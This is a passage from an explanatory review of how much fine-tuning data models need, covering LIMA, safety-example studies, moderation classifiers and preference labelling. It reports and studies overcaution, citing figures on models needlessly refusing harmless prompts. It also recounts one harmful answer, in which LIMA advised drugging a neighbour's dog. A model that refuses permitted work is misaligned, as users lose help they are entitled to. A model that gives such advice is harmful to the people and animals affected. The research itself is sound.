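- 65% against DaVinci003, an earlier OpenAI model trained on human preferences.

These figures include ties, so the same workers preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated half excellent and found that six failed to do what the prompt asked.

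The fifth comparison, with Alpaca, is the most useful here because Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned both models from the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, using 52,000 examples for Alpaca and 1,000 for LIMA. Workers tended to prefer LIMA. But a language model had written the answers in Alpaca's training set, so the two sets differed in authorship and style as well as size.

### Diversity, quality and quantity

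To separate these factors, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller, seven-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets. ChatGPT graded five answers to each test prompt for helpfulness, from 1 to 6.

| Factor | Training sets compared | Held constant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 2,000 Stack Exchange examples and 2,000 from wikiHow | Number of examples, high quality of answers | Stack Exchange significantly better |
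| Quality | 2,000 Stack Exchange examples with the filters and 2,000 without | Number of examples, source | Filtered set better by 0.5 points |
| Quantity | From 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples to 16 times as many | Source, filters | No improvement |

The diversity result is the least certain. Every wikiHow prompt is a "how to" question, but wikiHow's answers are also more than three times as long as Stack Exchange's, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the sources may differ in other ways. The quality result has a similar problem because the filters selected for votes, length and tone together, so the half-point difference doesn't show how much the votes contributed.

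The quantity result is cleaner, but it concerns adding more examples of the same kind, and a few examples of a new kind made a large difference. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 multi-turn conversations to the original 1,000 examples, the share of excellent replies in test conversations rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to one in 46. Adding six examples with detailed formatting instructions also greatly improved answers to such prompts, though the paper gives no score for this.

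### Thirteen examples about harmful requests

Very little of LIMA's training concerned values. Only 13 of the 1,000 prompts were toxic or malicious to some degree. For these, the researchers wrote answers that declined all or part of the request and explained why.

LIMA responded safely to 80% of the 30 sensitive prompts in the test set, including six of the ten with malicious intent. For example, it refused to give out a celebrity's address. It did worse when malicious intent was only implied. When a user wanted to slip something into a barking dog's food without the neighbours noticing, LIMA recommended a sedating allergy drug and explained which form was easiest to measure.

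With only ten malicious prompts, the true rate of safe answers could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. Zhou and colleagues don't report results for a version trained without the 13 examples, so we can't tell from the test how much those examples helped. They also didn't measure how often LIMA refused harmless requests, which a developer would need to know before deciding whether 13 examples were too few.

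### Why LIMA is not a test of consensus labels

LIMA's examples were carefully chosen, but agreement among a panel played little part in the selection. The 400 Stack Exchange answers were selected partly by crowd votes, with a minimum score of 10. The score is votes for minus votes against, so an answer with 110 for and 100 against would qualify. The researchers also considered only Reddit stories that were already popular. They tried to keep a uniform tone in the 200 answers they wrote themselves, but they don't describe having several people judge or discuss the same answer.

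The researchers agreed with one another no better than crowd workers did. On 50 pairs of model answers, the researchers measured how often two people made the same choice between "A is better", "B is better" and "neither". A match counted as one point, and half a point was given if only one of the two chose "neither". Agreement was 78% between two researchers, 82% between two crowd workers, and 81% between a researcher and a crowd worker.

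The gap between the researchers' 78% agreement and the crowd's 82% is only two points out of 50, too small to show that the crowd was more consistent. Two people choosing at random among the three options would score 56%. Correcting for chance, as kappa does, gives about 0.5 for the researchers and 0.6 for the crowd. These scores measure agreement on judgments of finished answers, and nobody measured agreement on the training examples.

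LIMA compares selected examples with larger or less carefully selected sets. A developer could reasonably conclude from it that the choice of examples matters, but it provides no evidence that a panel's consensus makes better training data than individual labels.

### LIMIT: one dataset and two kinds of test

Human and machine judges in LIMA's tests assessed which answer was better or more helpful, and style can strongly influence such judgments. *LIMIT* (Jha, Havens and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with two open models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, and added standard benchmarks with checkable answers. It compared LIMA's 1,000 examples with two general datasets of 59,300 and 56,200 examples, which contain many short factual questions and reading exercises.

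On LIMA's own test prompts, GPT-4 chose the smaller LIMA-trained model's answer over that of the model trained on the full general set 54.7% of the time, and the larger one's 60.7% of the time. On the benchmarks, however, the LIMA-trained models improved on the original models but did worse than those trained on the general sets, particularly in reading comprehension.

Jha and colleagues then tested whether dataset size explained the benchmark result. They trained the larger model on 1,000 examples drawn at random from its general set, and it matched the model trained on all 56,200. The smaller model needed 5,000 examples to do the same. Nobody had selected these examples for quality, so a small set could do well on the benchmarks without curation, provided it contained the right kinds of task.

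However, the random 1,000 examples were not an adequate substitute for the full set on every measure. GPT-4 preferred LIMA's answers 79.5% of the time over those of the model trained on the random examples, a much wider margin than against the model trained on the full set. More of the general data apparently improved the judged answers even after benchmark scores had levelled off.

Combining LIMA with the small random sets gave good results on both kinds of test. Jha and colleagues warn that GPT-4 tends to favour long, confident answers with bullet points, a style LIMA teaches. They trained each model only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

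### Tests of the superficial alignment hypothesis

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) showed that a judge can strongly prefer the answers of a less accurate model. They trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA and another on 1,000 worked maths problems. On school maths problems, the LIMA model got 14.7% right and the maths model 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time.

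Raghavendra and colleagues also trained models on increasing numbers of examples and sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew into the thousands. They conclude that the hypothesis is an oversimplification at best, because fine-tuning improves abilities as well as style.

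The dispute turns partly on what it means for a model to have an ability already. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring it by the length of the shortest program that makes the model reach a given score. The program includes any prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters that it needs, but not the original model. Written out, the complexity of task T at score δ for a model with parameters θ is

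C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program P for which score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ.

Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. The results support it. Before adaptation, three open models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school maths problems. One of them, Olmo3 32B, solved 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a short paragraph. It solved 78.4% with a program of about 150 kilobytes, and much longer programs barely improved on that.

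Other cases needed far more information. SmolLM3, a smaller model, needed a program of about six gigabytes to reach its best maths score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore don't dispute that more data can keep improving a model. They argue that earlier critics were asking about a higher score than a few examples could reach. Their definition clarifies the disagreement but makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because they don't specify how long a "short" program may be or how high the score must be.

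Their tasks were maths, translation and following instructions, so the results provide little evidence about values. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested values directly in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as supporters of different parties, disagreed, and fine-tuned models on mixtures of the two groups' answers. They varied one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

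The models learned more than how to format an answer. On questions covered in training, they exaggerated the proportions in the training data. If 70% of the examples gave one group's answer, the model typically gave that group's answer on more than 70% of the questions where it gave either group's. On questions left out of training, the models' answers shifted in the same direction, but less. When models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the proportions in the training data.

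This matters for minority judgments because fine-tuning itself can enlarge the majority's share. A developer who trains on everyone's answers instead of the majority vote may still get a model that underrepresents the minority. Liu and colleagues reversed such a skew with a second round of fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture. Preference training did this less reliably, although Bhatia and colleagues found that it can override values learned earlier if the preferred and rejected answers differ enough in the values they express.

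These results are compatible with the hypothesis, because fine-tuning may only have selected among views already in the models' pretraining data, as Solaiman and Dennison guessed about PALMS. That selection would be a minor adjustment for a maths problem, but judging whether a joke is acceptable consists entirely of choosing between known opinions.

The claim that fine-tuning draws heavily on what a model already knows has held up well, but the claim that about 1,000 examples are enough has held up only for style and for some tasks at moderate scores. For values, the evidence suggests that a small set can have a large effect, which makes it more important to select its answers well. It doesn't suggest that any carefully made set is good enough.

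### How many safety examples a model needs

Researchers have varied the number of examples most directly for one value-laden behaviour, refusing harmful requests. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions. They drew the harmful requests at random from an existing collection. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, mostly refusals, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

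Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. General abilities did not suffer. But with 2,000 examples, the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA had apparently learned to react to alarming words. It was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts, which included questions like "Where can I shoot a photo?"

The form of the examples also mattered. Models trained on harmful questions (such as how to break into a house) complied with harmful instructions (such as to write a guide to breaking in) more often than models trained on instructions. The examples had taught a habit that depended partly on how someone phrased the request. This is a different and less desirable kind of superficiality than the one LIMA describes.

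Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, compared a small, selected dataset with a larger one. They started with 41,000 harmful requests and had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, reason about each one using a written safety policy and then answer. GPT-4o scored the responses. They kept only those with full marks on every criterion, then reduced these to 1,000 while preserving a range of topics and sources. They used this set to fine-tune models that reason before answering, and compared it with SafeChain, an existing set of 40,000 examples.

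| Training set | Safe answers, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Safe answers, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 at random | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| STAR-1 method, 1,000 with medium scores | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 with top scores | 90.3% | 93.3% |

Using 40 times as much SafeChain data added only four or five percentage points. Choosing top-scoring examples over medium-scoring ones, using the same method and number of examples, added 14 points for the smaller model and nine for the larger. This second comparison is better evidence for selection than LIMA's because fewer other things changed. But a language model selected the examples by checking the answers against one policy, so the selection didn't involve agreement between people.

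The models trained on STAR-1 also refused too many harmless requests. Wang, Tu and colleagues wrote harmless variants of the harmful requests, paired them with helpful answers, and added up to 915 of these examples to the training data. The models then answered 78.1% of harmless borderline prompts, up from 68.9%, but gave safe answers to 90.3% of harmful prompts, down from 94.0%.

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) included harmless examples from the start. Half of their 2,400 examples are harmful requests, and the other half are harmless requests that sound dangerous. To choose the harmful requests, they used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, such as one for financial fraud, and covered as many safety-related features as possible. The next table gives average rates of unsafe answers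 and needless refusals for two base models.

| Training set | Examples | Llama 3.1: unsafe | Llama 3.1: needless refusals | Qwen3.5: unsafe | Qwen3.5: needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' selection | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 9.7% | 15.9% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random part | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.0% | 5.1% | 35.4% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 2.8% | 40.3% |
| WildJailbreak, random part | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% | 10.2% | 33.2% |
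| WildJailbreak, all | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 10.1% | 28.5% |

Li and colleagues emphasise that their small set has the best overall balance, and it does have the best combined score. But models trained on TRIDENT-Edge, which contains only harmful requests, gave about half as many unsafe answers or fewer, though they needlessly refused around twice as often. A developer who cares mainly about preventing harm could prefer TRIDENT-Edge.

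More data helped in some cases but not others. For Llama, training on the full WildJailbreak set gave clearly better results on both measures than training on a random part of it, while using the full TRIDENT-Edge set made little difference. One possible explanation is that only WildJailbreak includes harmless requests that look harmful, and learning to tell these from harmful requests takes more examples than learning to refuse. However, the two sets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

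The share of general examples in the training mixture also matters. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) varied this share from 10% to 60% in the safety training of *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, a small Brazilian Portuguese model, and the trend in needless refusals reversed at 40% to 50%. A count of safety examples is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what else the model trained on.

Developers also use safety examples to keep a safe model safe while they train it for another task. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), cutting these examples from 250 to 50 only slightly raised the attack success rate. *DataRx* (2026) found that quality could outweigh quantity. When models were learning maths, a small number of examples from the Aegis safety dataset made attacks much less successful, but adding more examples from BeaverTails, which has human safety labels, made the models less safe. The paper suggests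 that noisy examples were to blame, but it didn't test this by cleaning the labels and training again.

Some training methods are less sensitive to the amount of data. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a method that trains a model on its own outputs, and found that the method's advantage did not depend on dataset size. The paper also notes that carefully chosen harmful prompts are scarce and expensive while harmless ones are plentiful, so developers often settle for whatever mixture they can get.

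All these experiments also need someone to decide which refusals are needless. This is easy for a question about taking a photo, but Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that other people might disagree with some of their decisions about which requests are safe. Li and colleagues let a language model decide when they wrote their harmless examples, and kept no record of how people would have disagreed.

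One of LIMA's test prompts shows why that could change the results. A person asked how to get a colleague to leave his girlfriend, and LIMA replied that trying to break up a happy couple is unethical. Zhou and colleagues present this as a safe answer. Other readers might call it a needless refusal, since the request is legal and common. A model trained on their judgments would learn to help with such requests.

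## Moderation classifiers trained on a few hundred expert labels

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) compares language models fine-tuned on about 100,000 crowd labels with models fine-tuned on a few hundred labels from policy experts. Google's advertising team trained the models to recognise ads that break its rules, such as clickbait. Neither PALMS nor LIMA compared expert labels with crowd labels on the same task, and this study comes closer to doing so.

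Fewer than 1% of ads are clickbait, so experts who labelled a few hundred at random would see hardly any. The team therefore used active learning, in which a model helps choose the items that people label. Each round has five steps:

1. A language model reads a description of clickbait and labels a large pool of ads.
2. Software groups the ads labelled clickbait by similarity, and separately groups the ads labelled harmless. Where a clickbait group overlaps a harmless one, the model is probably confused.
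3. Within each overlap, the software finds pairs of very similar ads with different labels. If there are too many for the experts, it favours pairs that cover more of the range of ads.
4. Experts label the chosen ads.
5. A random part of the experts' labels goes into fine-tuning the model, and the rest into testing it.

The rounds end when the model's labels match the experts' labels as closely as the experts' labels match each other, or when the model stops improving. In the experiments, every model stopped improving after five or six rounds, before it reached that level of agreement.

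### Google's results

Krause and Chang fine-tuned two small Gemini models, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters, on a simpler and a harder task. For the simpler task, experts labelled 400 to 450 ads for training and about 250 for testing. For the harder one, they labelled about 250 for training and 150 for testing. Krause and Chang measured success by kappa because they assume that such tasks have no true answer beyond the experts' judgment.

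| Agreement with experts (kappa) | Simpler task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd labels | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Smaller model, trained on crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model, trained on expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Larger model, trained on crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model, trained on expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The reported gain of 55% to 65% is correct for the larger model, but the starting scores were low, and in absolute terms kappa rose by 0.20 and 0.15. With about 150 test ads, a kappa of 0.38 has a margin of error of roughly 0.15, so some of the gain on the harder task may be luck. The smaller model did no better than the crowd-trained model, but matching it with so few labels would still save a developer a lot of labelling.

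The experiments used between 220 and 400 times fewer labels. The factor of 10,000 in the title refers to larger models in Google's production systems, and Krause and Chang give no scores for those models.

Even the best expert-trained model agreed with the experts slightly less than the crowd labels did (0.56 against 0.59, and 0.38 against 0.41). The larger crowd-trained model agreed with the experts much less than its training labels did, so wrong labels can't fully explain its low score.

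Krause and Chang say that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' kappa is above 0.8. Their harder task doesn't quite fit this threshold, since the experts reached only 0.78 and the larger model still improved. The 0.8 threshold is a rule of thumb from their experience. To test it, they would have to train models on several expert-labelled sets with different levels of agreement.

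A kappa of about 0.8 also falls short of consensus. About 40% of the selected ads broke the rules, so the scores of 0.81 and 0.78 mean two experts disagreed on roughly one ad in ten. Krause and Chang don't say which label the model learned for those ads.

### What else differed between the two datasets

Random error is unlikely to explain the crowd-trained model's low score. If crowd workers also flagged about 40% of the selected ads, they disagreed with an expert on about 20% of them in the simpler task and 28% in the harder one. If those disagreements were random label flips, 100,000 crowd labels would be about as informative as 37,000 clean labels in the simpler task and 19,000 in the harder one, far more than the experts supplied.

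The expert and crowd datasets differed in more than who labelled them. Only the experts' ads were confusable cases chosen by the model. About 40% of the experts' ads broke the rules, compared with about 5% of the crowd's. The test ads came from the same selection as the expert training ads, and the same kind of expert labelled them.

The crowd set contained 5,000 bad ads (5% of 100,000), while the expert sets contained only about 100 to 180. But a model trained mostly on harmless ads learns to flag an ad only when the evidence is strong, and a large share of the ads in this test set were bad.

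A model's kappa can depend heavily on whether its cut-off suits the share of bad ads in the test set. Suppose a model gives each ad a score, and the scores of bad and harmless ads form two bell curves whose centres are 1.6 standard deviations apart. If 5% of ads are bad, the cut-off that minimises errors catches 15% of bad ads and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless ones. On a test set where 40% of ads are bad, that cut-off gives a kappa of 0.17. The best cut-off for the test set catches 71% of bad ads, wrongly flags 15% of harmless ones, and gives a kappa of 0.57.

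Krause and Chang don't report adjusting the cut-off or rebalancing the crowd data, so class balance could explain much of the gain. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the smaller model had the same change in class balance and did not improve.

A model that does better on the test's confusable pairs of ads may not do better in practice, because a working filter sees mostly ordinary ads.

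The experiment did not include a model trained on crowd labels for the selected ads. If such a model reached 0.56 on the simpler task, the experts' labels would have added nothing beyond the selection of ads, but if it stayed at 0.36, the improvement would have come from the experts' judgment. Google seems to have had much of the data for this test, because it calculated the crowd's agreement with the experts on the selected ads and so must have had crowd labels for them. A full test would also rerun the selection with crowd labels from the start, since each round's labels affect which ads the model picks next.

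### How much selection helps on its own

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) compares two versions of a moderation classifier that differed only in how their additional training texts were selected. Both started with the same 6,000 labelled public texts and added about 2,000 texts from OpenAI's own traffic in each of three rounds. One version used random selection, while the other used active learning, mixing random texts with texts that the current classifier scored as likely violations or classified with low confidence.

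About 40% of the actively selected texts broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the selected texts and 0.03% of the random ones, so a round of 2,000 texts would contain about 13 threats with active selection and, on average, fewer than one with random sampling. The classifier trained on selected texts improved more in every category than the one trained on random texts. Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, found the same pattern in simulations on two datasets of abusive language. Active learning matched training on the full dataset with a fraction of the labels and was especially useful when abuse was rare.

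Hakimi and colleagues came closest to the comparison that Google left out by trying active learning with crowd labels. They trained four classifiers on their dataset of TikTok comments about immigration and tested them against the majority label of several workers. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives hostile and other comments equal weight, averaged over the four classifiers. The selected comments are those the classifier was least certain about. Selecting by uncertainty was the most consistently successful of the four selection methods.

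| Training labels | Average score | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|
| 530 crowd labels, mostly random comments | 0.691 | $44 |
| 530 crowd labels, mostly selected comments | 0.707 | $44 |
| 3,800 crowd labels | 0.732 | $316 |
| 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2 | 0.750 | $28 |

Selection added less than two points, and Hakimi and colleagues conclude that no method reliably beat random choice. Buying seven times as many crowd labels helped more. Selection helped so little because even a random sample contained plenty of hostile comments. A language model had already narrowed the pool from 278,000 comments to the 26,000 about immigration, and more than a fifth of those were hostile.

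Google's pool was much more like OpenAI's, with few violations among many harmless items. Selection could therefore account for a good part of Google's gain, though none of these experiments can show how much.

### CoPE and the search for a policy with one reading

To improve agreement, Markov and colleagues also held regular sessions on borderline texts and on cases where annotators and OpenAI's auditors disagreed, then made the instructions more concrete. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), from the moderation company Zentropi and Stanford, took this much further in *CoPE*. They rewrote each policy until they thought it left almost no room for interpretation, and trained a model to apply whatever policy it receives.

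They used a procedure they call binocular labelling to find vague clauses in a policy. They wrote the policy and had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, reword it as thoroughly as possible without changing its meaning. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, then labelled the same posts under both wordings. If a post got the same label twice, they accepted the label without checking it. If the labels differed, they read the post, chose the label more faithful to the policy, and worked out which phrase had made the labels differ.

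Suppose a policy bans "attacks on people for their religion", and a reworded version bans "hostility towards people because of their faith". A joke about a bishop's hat might be allowed under one wording and banned under the other. The policy writers would then have to specify whether mockery counts, and whether a bishop's hat is part of a religion. The writers repeated this process of rewording and clarifying until the labels under the two wordings matched with an F1 above 0.9.

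People read only the mismatches, which saves a great deal of work. But the agreement is between two runs of the same tool. Chakrabarti and colleagues say that a policy is clear enough when independent people reach the same labels at least that consistently, yet their procedure doesn't measure agreement between people. If GPT-4 mistakes an African American English phrase for an insult under both wordings, the labels match and nobody reviews the post.

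Once they had a clear, moderate policy for a subject, they wrote four variations of it, from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects they made three to five further versions of each of the five policies by changing a detail, such as removing one group from the list of those protected. That produced about 15 to 25 policies, each with its own labels for the same posts.

The labels therefore contradict each other from one policy to the next, by design. A slur might violate a policy that bans all demeaning language but be acceptable under one that bans only threats of violence. A model that relied on a general sense of what is offensive would get one of the two wrong, so it has to use the text of the policy. These contradictions don't need to be removed from the training data, as is usually advised, because the policy that comes with each post explains them.

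CoPE's dataset is much larger than Google's. Zentropi's *CoPE-A* (2024), the model's documentation, reports about 60,000 labels, each for a different pairing of policy and post. Software produced most of the labels, while people focused on the policies and the mismatches. The trained model has nine billion parameters and answers only "1" or "0". The next table compares its F1 scores with those of the much larger GPT-4o.

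| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Zentropi's test | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, outside test (Ethos) | 84% | 84% |
| Toxicity | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

The test posts and policies were not in the training data, but all the tests except Ethos came from Zentropi's own process. On Ethos the two models tied. GPT-4o scored low on harassment because it caught only 17% of violations, though it flagged no acceptable posts. Chakrabarti and colleagues didn't train a version without the contradictory policies, so their results show that the method works as a whole but not whether those policies are the reason.

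Newer general models have closed much of the gap. On a later test set, CoPE's successor, Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* (2026), averaged 0.81 across seven subjects, compared with 0.80 for the original CoPE, 0.78 for GPT-5.4 and 0.76 for the open Gemma 4 model on which Zentropi built the successor. GPT-5.4 did better on hate speech (0.91 against 0.87) and far worse on toxicity (0.58 against 0.80). It caught every toxic comment, but 59% of the comments it flagged were not toxic by Zentropi's definition, which in the original paper covers only incivility towards other people in the conversation. A user with a broader definition might consider some of those comments toxic.

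### Instructions or examples

A platform can also give its policy to a general model instead of training a classifier. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written rules or past decisions guide such models better. The researchers collected 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network. Two researchers labelled each post under the site's policy, and a third settled disagreements.

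In the rules condition, each model received up to 3,014 words of policy, with definitions, the reasons behind them, and detailed inclusions and exceptions. In the examples condition, it received the definitions, ten posts that Bluesky had moderated under each label, and ten safe posts. On 1,000 random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60 with the full rules and 0.59 with the most typical examples. Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22, mainly because it missed most violations.

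The tie is less precise than it looks because only about 27 of the random posts (2.7%) were unsafe. Cleaner examples might also have done better, since the examples came from Bluesky's past decisions and the researchers judged only 84% of a sample of such posts to be unsafe. But examples cost 2.7 times as much as rules with Gemini and made the open Gemma 4 model about 6.5 times slower, partly because they included images.

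The detailed rules mattered more than the statement of principles. With definitions alone, the models flagged far more posts than the researchers did, and adding the detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rate. Fuller definitions led Hettiachchi and colleagues' crowd workers to flag more, perhaps because those definitions listed kinds of hate speech, while Bluesky's detailed rules include many exceptions.

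Even a 3,000-word policy did not settle the hard cases. The two researchers had labelled the whole collection with a kappa of 0.81, but it included 1,000 posts from news organisations, universities and similar accounts, none of which they judged unsafe. Two of the researchers then took only the posts that Gemma 4 and another open model, Qwen 3.5, had labelled differently, and judged which model's label was better. Their kappa was 0.27. One such post described in crude terms what Christ could do for its author. Gemma 4 labelled it intolerant and Qwen 3.5 labelled it rude, and parts of the policy supported each label.

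When one model labelled a post rude and the other labelled it safe, the researchers agreed on which decision was better only 40% of the time. A high kappa on a mixed collection of posts is therefore weak evidence that a policy settles how to label the ones people disagree about.

### Where the dispute goes

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two purposes for labelling and recommend that anyone building a dataset choose one and say which. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own opinions, so the dataset works like a survey. In prescriptive labelling, they apply one belief set out in the guidelines. Google's expert labelling and CoPE's policies are both prescriptive.

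Suppose a policy protects religious groups but not homeless people, and 30% of workers think a comment about homeless people is hateful. In a descriptive dataset, 30% of the labels for that comment would be "hateful". If the workers are instead told to apply the policy, they should all answer "not hateful", and any other answer is a mistake. The resulting dataset would not include the opinion of the 30%.

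This gives the developer a clear definition of error, which the crowd datasets lacked. It also makes the disagreement visible, because anyone can read and criticise the list of protected groups. With a model like CoPE, the developer can change the rule by editing that list, without buying new labels. Chakrabarti and colleagues hope that small communities will use this to enforce their own standards instead of a large platform's. They concede that difficult questions about what to allow remain, and they think the technology makes them harder to avoid.

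A group that is always outvoted on a large platform could benefit from a classifier trained on a few hundred expert labels if it runs its own forum. On the large platform, it still depends on whoever writes the policy. Even if four out of five members want homeless people on the policy's list of protected groups, their votes on individual comments will not change the list.

The demand for clarity also limits which criteria a policy can include. Chakrabarti and colleagues left out criteria that require readers to infer the author's intention, because readers apply them inconsistently. That excludes much of what people consider when they decide whether a remark was a joke or an insult. Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that having to spell out the criteria may be valuable in itself, but it may not always be. In Kraus and Kroll's television example, precise rules for violence produced consistent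 but absurd categories.

Developers now apply written policies to other people's labels as well. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that the company Reflection made for reviewing chatbot conversations. A jury of language models labelled about 60,000 training records under the company's policy. In a check, the jury matched the majority of three human annotators on 88% of users' requests and 83% of chatbot responses.

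For one version of their tests on public benchmarks, Ovalle and colleagues removed about 16% of the items because two language models agreed that the original label conflicted with the policy. This is a reasonable way to test whether a classifier follows that policy, and they also report results on the full benchmarks. But the filter removes both labels that were probably careless and labels from people applying different standards. After this filtering, several models scored above 95% on some benchmarks, which Ovalle and colleagues take as a sign that the tests are becoming too easy. However, removing labels that conflict with the policy would also raise the scores of any model that follows it.

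Markov and colleagues warn that a majority vote can silence marginalised people. A written policy can do the same before anyone labels a post. A platform could reduce that risk by testing a disputed clause before adopting it. For example, it could run the policy over a month of comments with and without homeless people on the list, then show both sides the comments whose labels changed. Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest this kind of experiment for moderation teams, and a platform could also include the people who objected to the clause.

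## Preference comparisons collected from many annotators

A written policy can settle which comments to remove, but it is harder to write down what makes one chatbot answer better than another. Developers therefore collect preference comparisons and use them to train a reward model, whose scores guide the chatbot's training.

Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

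P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the annotators' choices as closely as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the annotator chose. A model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.693.

Suppose a user asks for a joke about priests. Answer A tells a mild one, answer B politely declines, and 60% of annotators prefer A. The best-fitting gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, compared with 2.94 for a 95/5 split. Because the model has one scale for everyone, it represents the 60/40 split as a small difference in quality. Two nearly identical answers that everyone struggles to tell apart could produce the same gap, though nobody would much mind which of those the chatbot gave. With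 the joke, 40% of people may get an answer they object to.

A small gap in scores can greatly change the chatbot's behaviour. In the usual method, a setting called β limits how far training can move the chatbot from its original behaviour, and training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/β). With β at 0.1, a common choice, that factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A chatbot that told the joke half the time before training would tell it 98% of the time afterwards. If the developer had first merged the votes into one majority label, the gap would be even larger.

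A single scale also can't represent some patterns of opinion. If three equal groups rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The formula's best fit gives all three answers the same score, which predicts an even split on every pair.

### How often annotators agree

People comparing chatbot answers typically agree on 60% to 80% of pairs. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students compared 300 pairs of Chinese answers, and any two of them agreed 77% to 80% of the time. *TaP* reports agreement of 60% to 75% in earlier work. If all disagreements were independent mistakes, the earlier formula for noisy labels would make each label worth 2a − 1 clean ones, where a is the agreement rate. A label would then be worth 0.56 of a clean one at 78% agreement and 0.2 at 60%.

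Some of the disagreement is avoidable. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had comparisons relabelled in several ways and checked the new labels against their own verified ones. People working without AI tools matched 81% of the labels on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. When people and language models worked together, the match rose to 87% on objective questions but only 77% on subjective ones, where better fact-checking helps much less because the dispute isn't about facts. Showing the language models similar pairs that the team had already labelled raised the figures to 93% and 84%, perhaps because the models learned the team's standards.

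In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure, a weighted kappa of 0.89 on 40,476 comparisons. Weighted kappa penalises larger disagreements more heavily. Three to five annotators rated each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points, before calculating kappa.

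This procedure can hide disagreement between annotators. If three people rate a pair 2 and two rate it −2, the procedure drops the two dissenting ratings and the pair enters the dataset with perfect agreement. When five people rate a pair, at least three must favour the same answer, and their ratings can't be more than two points apart, so the second rule never rejects the pair. Wang and colleagues say that large disagreements suggest a task was "overly subjective" or that annotators missed something. They had already removed potentially unsafe prompts and answers, so the dataset contains few cases where judgments of harm would matter.

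### Labels with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations aren't preferences at all. They start from decades of survey research. In a study published in 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political questions at different times gave answers that were close to random, apparently because they had no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues think annotators do this too, and they divide annotations into four kinds:

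- non-attitudes, where the person has no preference but has to answer;
- constructed preferences, which the person forms on the spot from whatever seems important at the time;
- measurement artefacts, such as a misunderstood task;
- genuine preferences.

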